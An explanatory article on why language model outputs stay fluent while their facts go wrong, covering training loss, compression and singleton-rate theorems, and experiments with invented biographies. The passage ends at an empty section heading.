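# Why fluent form and factual content come apart in language model outputs

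## What fluent form and factual content are, and how they can separate

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, after training on a very large body of writing. The form and factual content of its output can succeed or fail fairly independently. *Form* means the grammar, layout, tone and expected kinds of detail that make a text look right for its genre. *Factual content* means the claims in a text that are true or false of the world. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement, produced by a model, that is false or has no basis. Its form is often flawless, such as a citation with authors, volume and page numbers for an article that does not exist.

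### A biography with and without its facts

Here is a short biography of an invented minor academic, the kind who might get one obituary. Bold type marks the factual details.

> Maren Oldquist was born in **Kettering** on **9 April 1931**, the daughter of a **schoolteacher**. She studied **botany** at the University of **Leeds** and then taught at the University of **Hull** until she retired in **1989**. She is best known for her work on **mosses**. She died in **1998**.

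Of the text's 54 words, two are the name, eleven state facts, and the other 41 come from the genre. Those 41 belong to *templates*, recurring patterns with slots for details, such as "X was born in Y". We can now imagine giving the name to a writer who has read thousands of such biographies but has never heard of Oldquist.

> Maren Oldquist was born in **Norwich** on **22 October 1927**, the daughter of a **clergyman**. She studied **chemistry** at the University of **Bristol**, then taught at the University of **Leicester** until she retired in **1985**. She is best known for her work on **dyes**. She died in **2003**.

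After the name, 41 of 52 words (about 79%) match the true version, but every fact is wrong. A reader could not tell this from the text alone. The false details even fit together, with a chemist who works on dyes and retires at a believable age, because coherence is also part of the genre. The division between form and fact is a little rough, since "retirement" is itself a small factual claim and a real writer would sometimes choose a different sentence. Still, a writer could not work out that Kettering belongs in this biography just by being good at writing biographies.

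Real models behave much like this writer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model to give Kalai's birthday in day-month format, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers were in the right format, but all were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three popular chatbots each gave a believable computer science title and a year, but none got either right.

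### What the training objective measures

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For easy sums, treat each word of the biography as one token. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training then looks up the token that really comes next and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.9 for "born" costs 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 for "Kettering" costs 4.6. The average penalty over all T positions is the *cross-entropy loss*:

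$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this number, L. *Perplexity*, which is e raised to the power L, is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among.

Suppose a model that knows only the genre assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the 41 genre words in the true biography and 0.01 to each of the eleven fact words. Its loss is about 1.06 and its perplexity about 2.9. If it then learns only that Oldquist was born in Kettering, the total penalty on the text falls by 4.5 and the perplexity drops to about 2.6. Learning this helps only with texts about her. Raising the probability of each of the 41 genre words from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the total penalty by about 90, and by a similar amount on every other biography in the training data.

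The formula has no term for truth. A wrong birthplace is one badly predicted token among 52, and it adds as much to the loss as any other equally surprising word. Even so, the eleven fact words in this example account for over nine-tenths of the loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in real models, based on the loss on some ten million individual tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but the average came mostly from a minority of tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the right token a chance of between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. Many of those tokens are presumably not facts, since an author's choice of adjective is also hard to predict. Training does push models to learn facts, but that pressure is spread over an enormous number of separate facts, each of which only rarely helps prediction.

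Because perplexity is averaged over a whole text, it also doesn't show which tokens were hard to predict. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes a finer measure, which compares two texts that differ in a few pivotal tokens and computes what share of the difference in perplexity those tokens explain. A share of 1 means they explain all of it.

A model that has learned how common each birthplace is in general, but nothing about any individual, has a lowest loss it can reach. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the "no knowledge baseline". With 100 equally common towns, the baseline is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6, and the model reaches it by giving every town the same probability. This even spread accurately reflects the model's ignorance, but to write the sentence, the program has to draw one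 town from it. Form and content separate at this step, because a sentence with "Norwich" in it reads exactly like one written by someone who looked up the birthplace.

### From text predictor to assistant

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. It completes "Maren Oldquist was born in" with the name of a town, and it may well follow a question with more questions, as on a quiz sheet.

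*Post-training* is the set of later training stages that turn a base model into an assistant. A base model might follow "Who was Maren Oldquist?" with another quiz question, whereas an assistant would answer it. The stages are imitation of good answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If raters prefer a full biography of Oldquist to "I have no information about her", the reward model will come to score full biographies highly, whether or not they are true.

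An *abstention* is a response that declines to answer or admits ignorance, such as "I have no information about her." A model can also hedge by lowering the *specificity* of a claim, meaning how much it rules out. "Born in England" is less specific than "born in Kettering" and more likely to be right. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state correctly without looking anything up, and it resides in the model's weights, or parameters. *Entity frequency* is how often a person, place, work or organisation appears in the training data. It is high for Einstein and would be close to zero for Oldquist.

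*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect some property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers might record the activations for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", along with thousands of similar pairs, and train the probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

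The usual score for such a signal is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements get values of 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement has the higher value in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect signal scores 1.0.

### The older debate about form and meaning

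Before chatbots were common, linguists were debating what a system can learn from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them from statistics alone. The octopus can manage small talk, and it can answer plans for a coconut catapult with stock praise. But when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it can't give useful advice because it has never connected words like "rope" with the things they refer to.

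*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the strength of this argument depends on the definition of meaning. The argument is convincing if meaning is a relation to something outside language, and less so on other standard definitions. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) have since given the argument a mathematical form in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*. They prove an upper limit on how well any representation of an utterance can recover what the speaker meant. This limit falls as the meaning depends more on context that the words leave out.

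The argument does not apply to Oldquist's birthplace, though, because the obituary states it outright instead of leaving it to unspoken context. A lack of contact with the world would also affect what models say about everyone equally, but Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *formal competence*, which is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from *functional competence*, which is the ability to use language in the world and includes knowing facts. People can lose one and keep the other. Patients with semantic dementia, for example, may speak fluently but no longer know that pumpkins are orange. Mahowald and colleagues argue that models have near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. One model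 trained on about as much text as a child might encounter scored 86% on a grammar test where people score 89%. Yet even large models routinely make false statements, which the researchers find unsurprising in systems trained to continue text plausibly.

A gap in performance between formal and functional tasks does not prove that a model uses separate mechanisms for them. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the small subnetworks, or circuits, that five models use to perform ten tasks. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another. The division was clearer when the researchers tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another, because circuits did better on tasks of their own type.

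Another possible reply is that form and fact differ only in how often they recur. Michaud and colleagues theorize that a network learns discrete units, starting with the most frequently used, and that a unit that retrieves a fact is the same kind of thing as one that carries out a general skill. "Was born in" and "Kettering" would then differ greatly in frequency but not in kind. This view gets some support from evidence that rarity hurts grammar too. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) reports that BERT, an early Google language model, generally makes verbs agree with their subjects but struggles when the words are infrequent.

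Language models can learn rare forms partly from related, more common ones. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small models on 100 million words after removing every example they could detect of the construction in "a beautiful five days". The models still preferred the correct wording to all four corrupted versions in 47% of cases, compared with about 70% for models that had seen the examples and 6.25% by chance. They probably learned it from related phrases such as "a few days". An arbitrary birthplace has no similar facts to learn from, so sentences about other people's home towns do almost nothing to make a model more likely to name Kettering as Oldquist's. Learning therefore depends on how often a pattern *or anything like it* recurs, which makes isolated facts among the hardest things in language to learn. Frequency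 alone may not determine the order of learning either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival accounts in which models can learn some skills only after learning the skills they build on.

### Three explanations

The *learning explanation* adopts this amended view and holds that models learn form sooner and better because its patterns recur far more often than any single fact. Two findings would support it. One is that error rates fall steadily the more often an entity appears in the training data. The other is that base models trained only on true text still make things up, since raters or rewards could not have caused those errors. Errors about facts a model has demonstrably learned would suggest that the explanation is incomplete.

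According to the *read-out explanation*, models have internal signs of ignorance that do not control what they write. Strong evidence for this would be a probe that separates familiar from unfamiliar names in a model that still invents biographies for the unfamiliar ones. Behaviour can provide weaker evidence. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names of events, places and works, and tested six models of modest size on them. The models wrongly accepted that the thing existed 16.2% of the time when asked directly, but supplied an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. It seems that in many cases a model could reject the name but still explained it when the question assumed that it existed. Rates varied widely between models, from 7.3% to 73.3%, and the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on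 real ones.

Models can fail to use facts they have learned, as well as signals of their own uncertainty. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one detail that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models made many of these errors even though they gave the relevant facts correctly when asked for them separately. The paper attributes the errors to associations that are very frequent in the training data, so learning is again part of the explanation.

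The two explanations are compatible with each other and with the *incentive explanation*, which is that training and grading reward answers that look complete and confident over answers that are accurate or modest. Rarity could explain why Kettering is missing from the weights, poor read-out could explain why the model completes the sentence anyway, and incentives could explain why post-training doesn't remove the habit. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The best evidence for this explanation would be that changing the reward changes how often a model makes things up while the facts stored in its weights stay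 the same. GPT-4's loss of calibration during reinforcement learning offers some support, but it showed overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, which is different from inventing a birthplace.

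## Why statistical theory predicts that form is learned first and rare facts last

Predicting text and compressing it are closely related. A program that gives the next word probability p can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, so "Kettering" takes 6.6 bits at a probability of 0.01 and almost none at 0.99. The cross-entropy loss is therefore the average compressed length of a word, apart from the choice of unit. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* to work out what a model should learn first.

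### Training as compression

Pan and colleagues treat training as the construction of a two-part code. One part describes the model, and the other records whatever the model fails to predict:

$$\text{total length} = K(M) + L_M(X)$$

Here K(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, and L_M(X) is the number needed to store the text X with that model's help. Adding a pattern to the model shortens the total only if the pattern saves more bits in the text than it adds to the model. With 100 equally common towns, recording that Oldquist came from Kettering takes at least 6.6 bits, plus more to identify her. It saves 6.6 bits each time a text gives her birthplace, so if only one obituary does so, the total is shorter without the fact in the model. The words "was born in" appear in every biography, so a pattern that saves even two bits each time saves two million bits over a million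 biographies.

A small model that compresses well will therefore contain grammar and stock phrasing. A larger one will add widely repeated facts, and a still larger one will add rarer facts. The *Kolmogorov structure function* gives the smallest possible L_M(X) for each limit on K(M). No program can compute it exactly, so Pan and colleagues use it as a guide and prove their results under simplified assumptions about how text is generated.

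### A fixed syntax and a growing stock of facts

In the Syntax-Knowledge model, every sentence starts from a piece of knowledge, such as Alice's date of birth. The type of knowledge determines the family of templates, and a random choice within that family gives either "Alice was born on" or "Alice entered the world on", followed by the date. The syntax part has a fixed number of parameters however much text there is, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing, and a few subjects get most of the mentions.

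To generate such a stock, Pan and colleagues use a random process that statisticians explain with a restaurant. Each sentence is a customer, and each table is a cluster of knowledge, such as the facts about one person. The n-th customer chooses a table with these probabilities:

$$P(\text{join table } k) = \frac{N_k - a}{n - 1 + \beta}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\beta + aT}{n - 1 + \beta}$$

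N_k is the number of customers at table k, and T is the number of occupied tables. The parameter a, which is at least 0 and less than 1, controls how readily new tables open, while β matters mainly at the start. Suppose a is 0.5, β is 0, and 100 customers occupy 20 tables. The next customer has a 10% chance of opening a new table, a 29.5% chance of joining a particular table of 30, and a 0.5% chance of joining a particular table of one. Popular tables keep growing, and in the long run the i-th most popular has a share proportional to i^(−1/a). With a = 0.5, the tenth most common subject gets a hundredth as many mentions as the first.

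The main theorem concerns the excess loss, which is the loss per sentence above the minimum that the randomness of the text makes unavoidable. For the best possible predictor, the average excess loss over N sentences is at most of the order

$$\frac{C_{\text{knw}}}{N^{1-a}} + \frac{C_{\text{syn}}}{N}$$

N is the number of training sentences, and a is the same parameter as in the restaurant. C_syn is the number of template families multiplied by the number of parameters describing each family. C_knw is the number of parameters describing one cluster of knowledge. "Of the order" means the expression leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

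With a = 0.5, the knowledge term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A hundredfold increase in data divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term by only 10. If the two terms were equal at first, the knowledge term would make up 91% of the excess loss after this increase and 99% after another hundredfold increase.

Models may learn facts even more slowly from real text. Pan and colleagues also trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, and estimated that mentions of knowledge in it follow a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5. This puts a between 0.67 and 0.74, so a hundredfold increase in data reduces the knowledge term by a factor of only 3.3 to 4.6. The estimate is rough because they inferred it by matching the models' learning curves to those from artificial data.

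An upper limit alone does not prove that facts are learned slowly, since the true excess loss could be much lower. In an appendix, Pan and colleagues therefore prove a lower limit for the knowledge term that shrinks at the same rate, under slightly different assumptions. The term shrinks slowly because a model cannot predict facts it has not seen in training. With a = 0.5 and a million sentences, any subject below about rank 1,000 has probably not appeared, and such subjects account for about 0.06% of new sentences. Training on 100 times as many sentences moves the cut-off to rank 10,000 but reduces that share only tenfold, to 0.006%.

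One experiment tested the predicted order on 400,000 invented people with six attributes each, including birth city and employer. Each attribute had 50 templates, and the number of mentions per person followed a power law. Early in training, the loss fell for everyone, however often they were mentioned, as expected if the model was learning the templates they all shared. After that, it fell first for the people with the most mentions and later for the rest.

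The same reasoning applies to later training on examples in a new format, such as questions and answers. With n such examples, the part of the excess loss that comes from the format falls in proportion to 1/n, so the model learns the format quickly. If the facts resemble those in the original training data, the model has little left to learn about them. Pan and colleagues call this argument heuristic because it assumes that wording and facts are independent.

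The Syntax-Knowledge model assumes part of its conclusion. A fixed number of parameters generally leads to a 1/N rate, so much of the result follows from treating syntax as fixed and knowledge as unlimited. Rare grammatical constructions are also harder to learn, so the theorem is better evidence about common templates and rare facts than about grammar and knowledge in general.

### Facts that appear exactly once

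*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives, for a simple case, a minimum rate at which a model will state falsehoods when it writes, which a high loss on rare facts does not show. The training data consist of n independent documents, each with at most one fact, and all the facts are true. The model then writes its own documents without a prompt. The theorem covers *arbitrary* facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. The paper's example is a sentence saying what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, and where, when and why.

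The first step is to estimate the *missing mass*, which is the share of future documents that will state a fact missing from the training data. Nobody can observe this share directly, but in 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The *Good-Turing estimate* is the share of training documents whose fact is a *singleton*, meaning that it appears exactly once in the training data. If a document is removed at random, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it was a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the chance that a random training document would have added a new fact to the others.

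Here is an invented collection of a million documents:

| Times each fact appears | Number of facts | Number of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The singleton rate is 200,000 out of 1,000,000 documents, or 20%, so about one new document in five should state a fact that is not in the collection. The theorem uses this rate, not the share of different facts that are singletons, which is 65% here.

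The second step uses calibration, which here concerns how often the model produces each statement, not whether its confidence matches how often it is correct. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 statements a one-in-a-million chance, those statements together should appear in about one in a thousand real documents. Let U be the set of statements absent from the training data, p(U) the share of real documents that contain one, and g(U) the share of the model's documents that do. If the model is calibrated, g(U) is close to p(U), which is about 20% here.

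Finally, almost all of the unseen statements are false, because there are far more lunches that Alexa Wilkins did not eat than lunches that she did. The facts are arbitrary, so the model has no way to pick out the true ones. If H is the set of false statements, the argument as a whole is

$$g(H) \approx g(U) \approx p(U) \approx \text{singleton rate}$$

The exact theorem subtracts three corrections. With a probability of at least 1 − ε,

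$$g(H) \geq \text{singleton rate} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

Mis measures how far the model is from calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. For 99% certainty, ε is 0.01. The last correction is then 0.6 percentage points with a million documents, and the correction before it is 0.03 points with a million false statements for every true one. A perfectly calibrated model trained on the invented collection must therefore make false statements at least 19.3% of the time.

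No general argument could raise this minimum much. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that, in a case like this one, repeats a training fact 80% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20%. The program is close to calibrated and errs at most 20% of the time.

The theorem applies however intelligent the model is. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is a good prediction for a phone keyboard, but a program that writes whole sentences about what strangers ate for lunch will almost always be wrong. Kalai and Vempala expect that even a "super-intelligent" model would make things up if its goal were predictive accuracy. A base model could therefore have a perfect internal record of which facts it lacks and still write a false sentence, which is relevant to the read-out explanation.

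### From writing statements to classifying them

This first theorem leaves out prompts and abstentions, and it is of little use for birthdays. There are only 364 false dates for each true one, so at 99% certainty the correction for the ratio of true to false statements would be 82 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues removed these limits in 2025 by comparing writing with a task that they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives an even mix of valid texts and random errors and has to label each one. Any language model can serve as the classifier if it labels a text "valid" whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Without prompts, the result is

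$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_IIV is the share of texts it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration that compares the share of the model's output above the probability threshold with the share of real text above it.

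An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of all possible errors and rejects a tenth of valid text, which gives a misclassification rate of 10%. Each accepted error has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. Since the model is calibrated, about another tenth of its output lies below the threshold. Hardly any of that can be valid, because there are few valid texts and those below the threshold have tiny probabilities. About 20% of the model's output is therefore errors, which is twice the misclassification rate.

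Kalai and colleagues' examples fit the earlier point that a model can learn form from related cases, but not arbitrary facts. A classifier trained on enough English can reject a misspelled greeting it has never seen, but no pattern separates a stranger's real birthday from the other 364 dates.

A model still makes form errors if it is too simple for the pattern. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot use the pronoun at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the pronoun is too far back. If half the sentences begin with "she" and half with "he", the model must get at least half of them wrong.

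For arbitrary facts, the 2025 version recovers the singleton rule with prompts included:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

N is now the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and the singleton rate counts the questions answered exactly once in training. For birthdays, the second term is half a percentage point. The third is also about half a point with a billion examples, but nearly 12 points with a million. If the singleton rate were 20%, a calibrated model would err at least about 19% of the time with a billion examples and at least about 8% with a million. The theorem holds with 99% probability.

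### Calibration, abstention and arbitrary facts

The theorems require a roughly calibrated base model, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces one. They consider multiplying every probability above the threshold by a number slightly greater than 1, then rescaling so that the total is still 1, and show that δ equals the steepness of the loss under this change. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment up or down would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument works for any model flexible enough to make that adjustment. It does not apply to post-training that optimizes something other than the loss, which is consistent with GPT-4 becoming less calibrated during reinforcement learning.

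Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration helps a model avoid errors only if the model also stops saying anything new. Their measure, *innovation*, is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumptions about arbitrary facts, and with a million unseen statements for every fact, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of a model's new statements would be false. They also prove that no amount of training data would remove the errors, provided the model keeps producing new statements. One version of the 2024 theorem had left that possibility open because it has a correction that grows with the amount of training data.

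This result is so strong because the framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it, and as a hallucination otherwise, whether or not it is true. Das and Srivastava tried to relax this by training very simple models on about 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the rate of hallucination closely followed the rate of innovation. But the judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether each new text could be a review, which tests form and gives little evidence about false facts.

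In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran a more direct test. They used models that predict each item from the one before it, trained them on lists of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate). As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false combinations rose from about 0% to about 50%. A false-combination rate below the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. The relationship differed between types of model, so Miao and Kearns treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect, not a way to calculate error rates.

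Miao and Kearns then made models less calibrated on purpose. In one experiment they fine-tuned Google's T5-Small model on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. Near the end of training they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, and the rate of false output fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition. In two of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, late repetition made errors more common, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think that repetition concentrates a model's output on facts it has learned well, which would fit the argument about innovation. They warn that it could make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

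Abstention is another way to give up calibration. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. If 95% of the training examples give an answer, its δ is 0.95 and the lower limit on its error rate disappears. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They note that a database of answers combined with a calculator could reply correctly to a fixed set of questions and abstain on everything else. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) adds that constant abstention is a trivial solution, and that the real question is how many inputs a system can answer without ever being wrong. The 2025 theorem allows for training examples that say "I don't know", but they don't keep a base model that matches its data from making errors, because it will abstain only about as often as the data do. The version published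 in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both this argument about pretraining and the separate claim that grading rewards guesses.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary is probably hardest to defend for biographies. A model that knows where Oldquist studied and taught can guess that she was born in England, and her surname may narrow the region. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that partly predictable facts weaken their minimum error rate, and give the example of people who always eat the same lunch. Documents with several related facts might also help a model avoid errors. But real training data contain falsehoods, which the theorems leave out and which would raise error rates. The singleton rate is therefore a reasonable prediction of the error rate for the least predictable details, such as the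 day of someone's birth, but a worse one for details that other facts help narrow down.

### Errors on facts that appear many times

In the invented collection, 80% of the documents state a fact that appears at least three times. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong, or to get systematic facts wrong, such as which of two numbers is larger. They note that most articles and books are probably mentioned more than once, so fabricated references need another explanation. They suggest limited capacity as one possibility.

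Pan and colleagues offer a theory of how limited capacity could produce these errors. They consider an ideal model built from the true distribution of facts, with only C bits to store them. Storing a common fact reduces the expected loss more than storing a rare one with the same number of bits, because the common fact comes up more often. Below a certain frequency, it is best not to store a fact at all, even if the training data repeat it many times. With a = 0.5, doubling the capacity roughly halves the excess loss and lets the model store rarer facts.

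Their experiment with 400,000 invented people showed such thresholds. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently failed on people who appeared fewer than 508 times, and more passes through the data made no difference. Larger models had lower thresholds. Before the smallest models had learned much about anyone, they got the city of a person's employer right about 7% of the time. This matches the no-knowledge baseline, since 7% of the entries were New York and the models gave the most common answer by default.

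When Pan and colleagues mentioned every person equally often, this gradual pattern disappeared. Accuracy stayed low until the models reached a critical size and then rose sharply, because storing facts about one person was no more useful than storing facts about another. This supports the idea that differences in frequency, and not just the total number of facts, determine which facts a model learns first.

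The threshold of 508 applies only to that model and that collection of people, because it depends on how many other facts the model has to store in the same space. Real training may also use capacity less efficiently than the ideal model does. Still, the models trained on FineWeb-Edu showed a similar cut-off on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Even after sufficient training, the smaller models could not answer questions about rarely mentioned subjects, while the larger ones could answer some.

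## Training experiments with invented people

It is hard to tell why a model gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly, because nobody knows exactly how often the training data included it, and the same question may have appeared there with its answer. Researchers avoid these problems by inventing a population, drawing every birthplace, degree and employer at random, and training a small model from scratch on the resulting biographies. Every fact is arbitrary in the sense of the previous section. The researchers decide how often each person appears, and they can withhold some sentence templates from training. If a model has only ever read that Oldquist "was born in" Kettering, and it correctly completes "Oldquist's home town is", it has learned the fact as well as the wording it was trained on.

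### Facts a model can recite but not retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) introduced this design in *Physics of Language Models*. They gave each of 100,000 invented people a six-sentence biography and trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the training text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Repetition didn't help, since the model had already trained on each biography 540 times, and a model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

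In the single-biography model, a probe for the person's employer was right about 2% of the time at most points in the text, and nearly 100% of the time only at the word just before the employer's name. The model had tied the employer to everything earlier in the biography, such as the birthday and the university, rather than to the person. In the model with varied biographies, the probe was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

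A model can therefore store a fact in its weights but be able to retrieve it only through the wording it learned. This complicates the learning explanation, because the number of mentions alone does not determine whether a model can use a fact. Fifty websites that copied Oldquist's obituary word for word might help a model less than five separate accounts of her life. Varied text about some people also seems to help a model recall facts about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave several biographies to each of a group of "celebrities" and only one to everyone else, accuracy also rose for the people with one.

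### Three phases of learning

Zucchet and colleagues adapted the design to track how knowledge forms during training. Each invented person has a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates, and for any given person the model trains on 20 of them and is tested on the other five. Every sentence gives the person's name and the type of attribute before its value, so the loss on the value measures what the model has learned about that person. In the standard run, a model with 44 million parameters trained for 16,000 steps on about two million newly assembled biographies of 64,000 people, or 32 per person.

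With 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and some 74,000 dates, the no-knowledge baseline is about 6.8 per detail. The model's loss fell to this level very quickly, as it learned which values each kind of detail can take. The loss then plateaued there, with accuracy near zero. The model gradually learned which details belonged to whom only after this plateau. A biography written during the plateau would contain plausible but false details, like the false biography of Oldquist.

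The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. One reason may be that the training data has to include the same person several times before a model can learn that birthplaces are tied to individuals. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a network without attention.

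Attention is the part of a standard language model that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau was the time the model needed to build an attention circuit for looking people up by name. To test this, they trained one model and saved copies at several points. They then trained a second model from scratch, using a saved copy's attention patterns throughout in place of its own. The second model learned faster when the copy came from later in the plateau. When the copy came from after the plateau, the second model learned without a plateau.

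Copies of the model from steps 500 and 1,000 did worse than an untrained copy. By then the model relied mostly on words like "was born in", which are enough to predict that some city comes next, and made little use of the name. Training corrects a network by passing each error back to the tokens that contributed to the prediction. If the name contributes almost nothing, the error on "Kettering" hardly reaches the part of the network that processes "Maren Oldquist". Learning the template therefore temporarily hindered learning the fact.

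Models learn facts late partly because each fact is rare, and partly because they must first build a general mechanism for retrieving facts. Seeing some people more often can help a model build this mechanism sooner. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, though the model then took longer to learn about the rarest people. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training on a small group first and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 95% accuracy.

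In a still simpler experiment, described in *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on strings of meaningless filler tokens that followed simple statistical rules. Each string had two slots for a pair of tokens that stood for a fact. The models learned where a fact belonged before they learned which fact to put there. But when each fact appeared in only one of ten templates, and the templates differed in both their filler and their slots, the models got both the facts and the filler statistics wrong on new combinations of fact and template. This happened even though they had seen every fact and every template about as often as before.

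### Confident errors about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. During the plateau, its loss on these people matched the baseline, which was the best it could do. Soon afterwards, as it began learning about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline because it was confidently predicting wrong details. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 800 possible towns has a loss of 6.7. If it instead puts 90% on Norwich and divides the rest equally among the others, its loss is 9.0 when the answer is Kettering.

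These errors can't come from falsehoods in the training data or from rewarding the model's answers, because the experiment had neither. The singleton rule doesn't explain them either, because each person appeared about 32 times and the singleton rate was close to zero. The network may have retrieved details that belonged to people with the same surname. The 64,000 people shared 1,000 surnames, so an unseen person had the same surname as roughly 64 people in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the answers about an unseen person.

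Another possible cause is that the model had little training on unfamiliar names. After the first few passes through the data, every name had already appeared, so training did not penalize overconfidence about new ones. On the web, by contrast, unfamiliar names keep appearing. However, gradually enlarging the population of invented people made little difference to the result, which suggests that this is not the only cause.

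The model was less confident about people it had not learned about than about people it had. Its top choice had a lower average probability, and its probabilities were more spread out. This modestly supports the read-out explanation, because the output probabilities contained a sign of ignorance that would not show in a sentence drawn from them. However, these are group averages, and the difference between them may not be large enough to identify individual errors.

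### What happens when new people arrive

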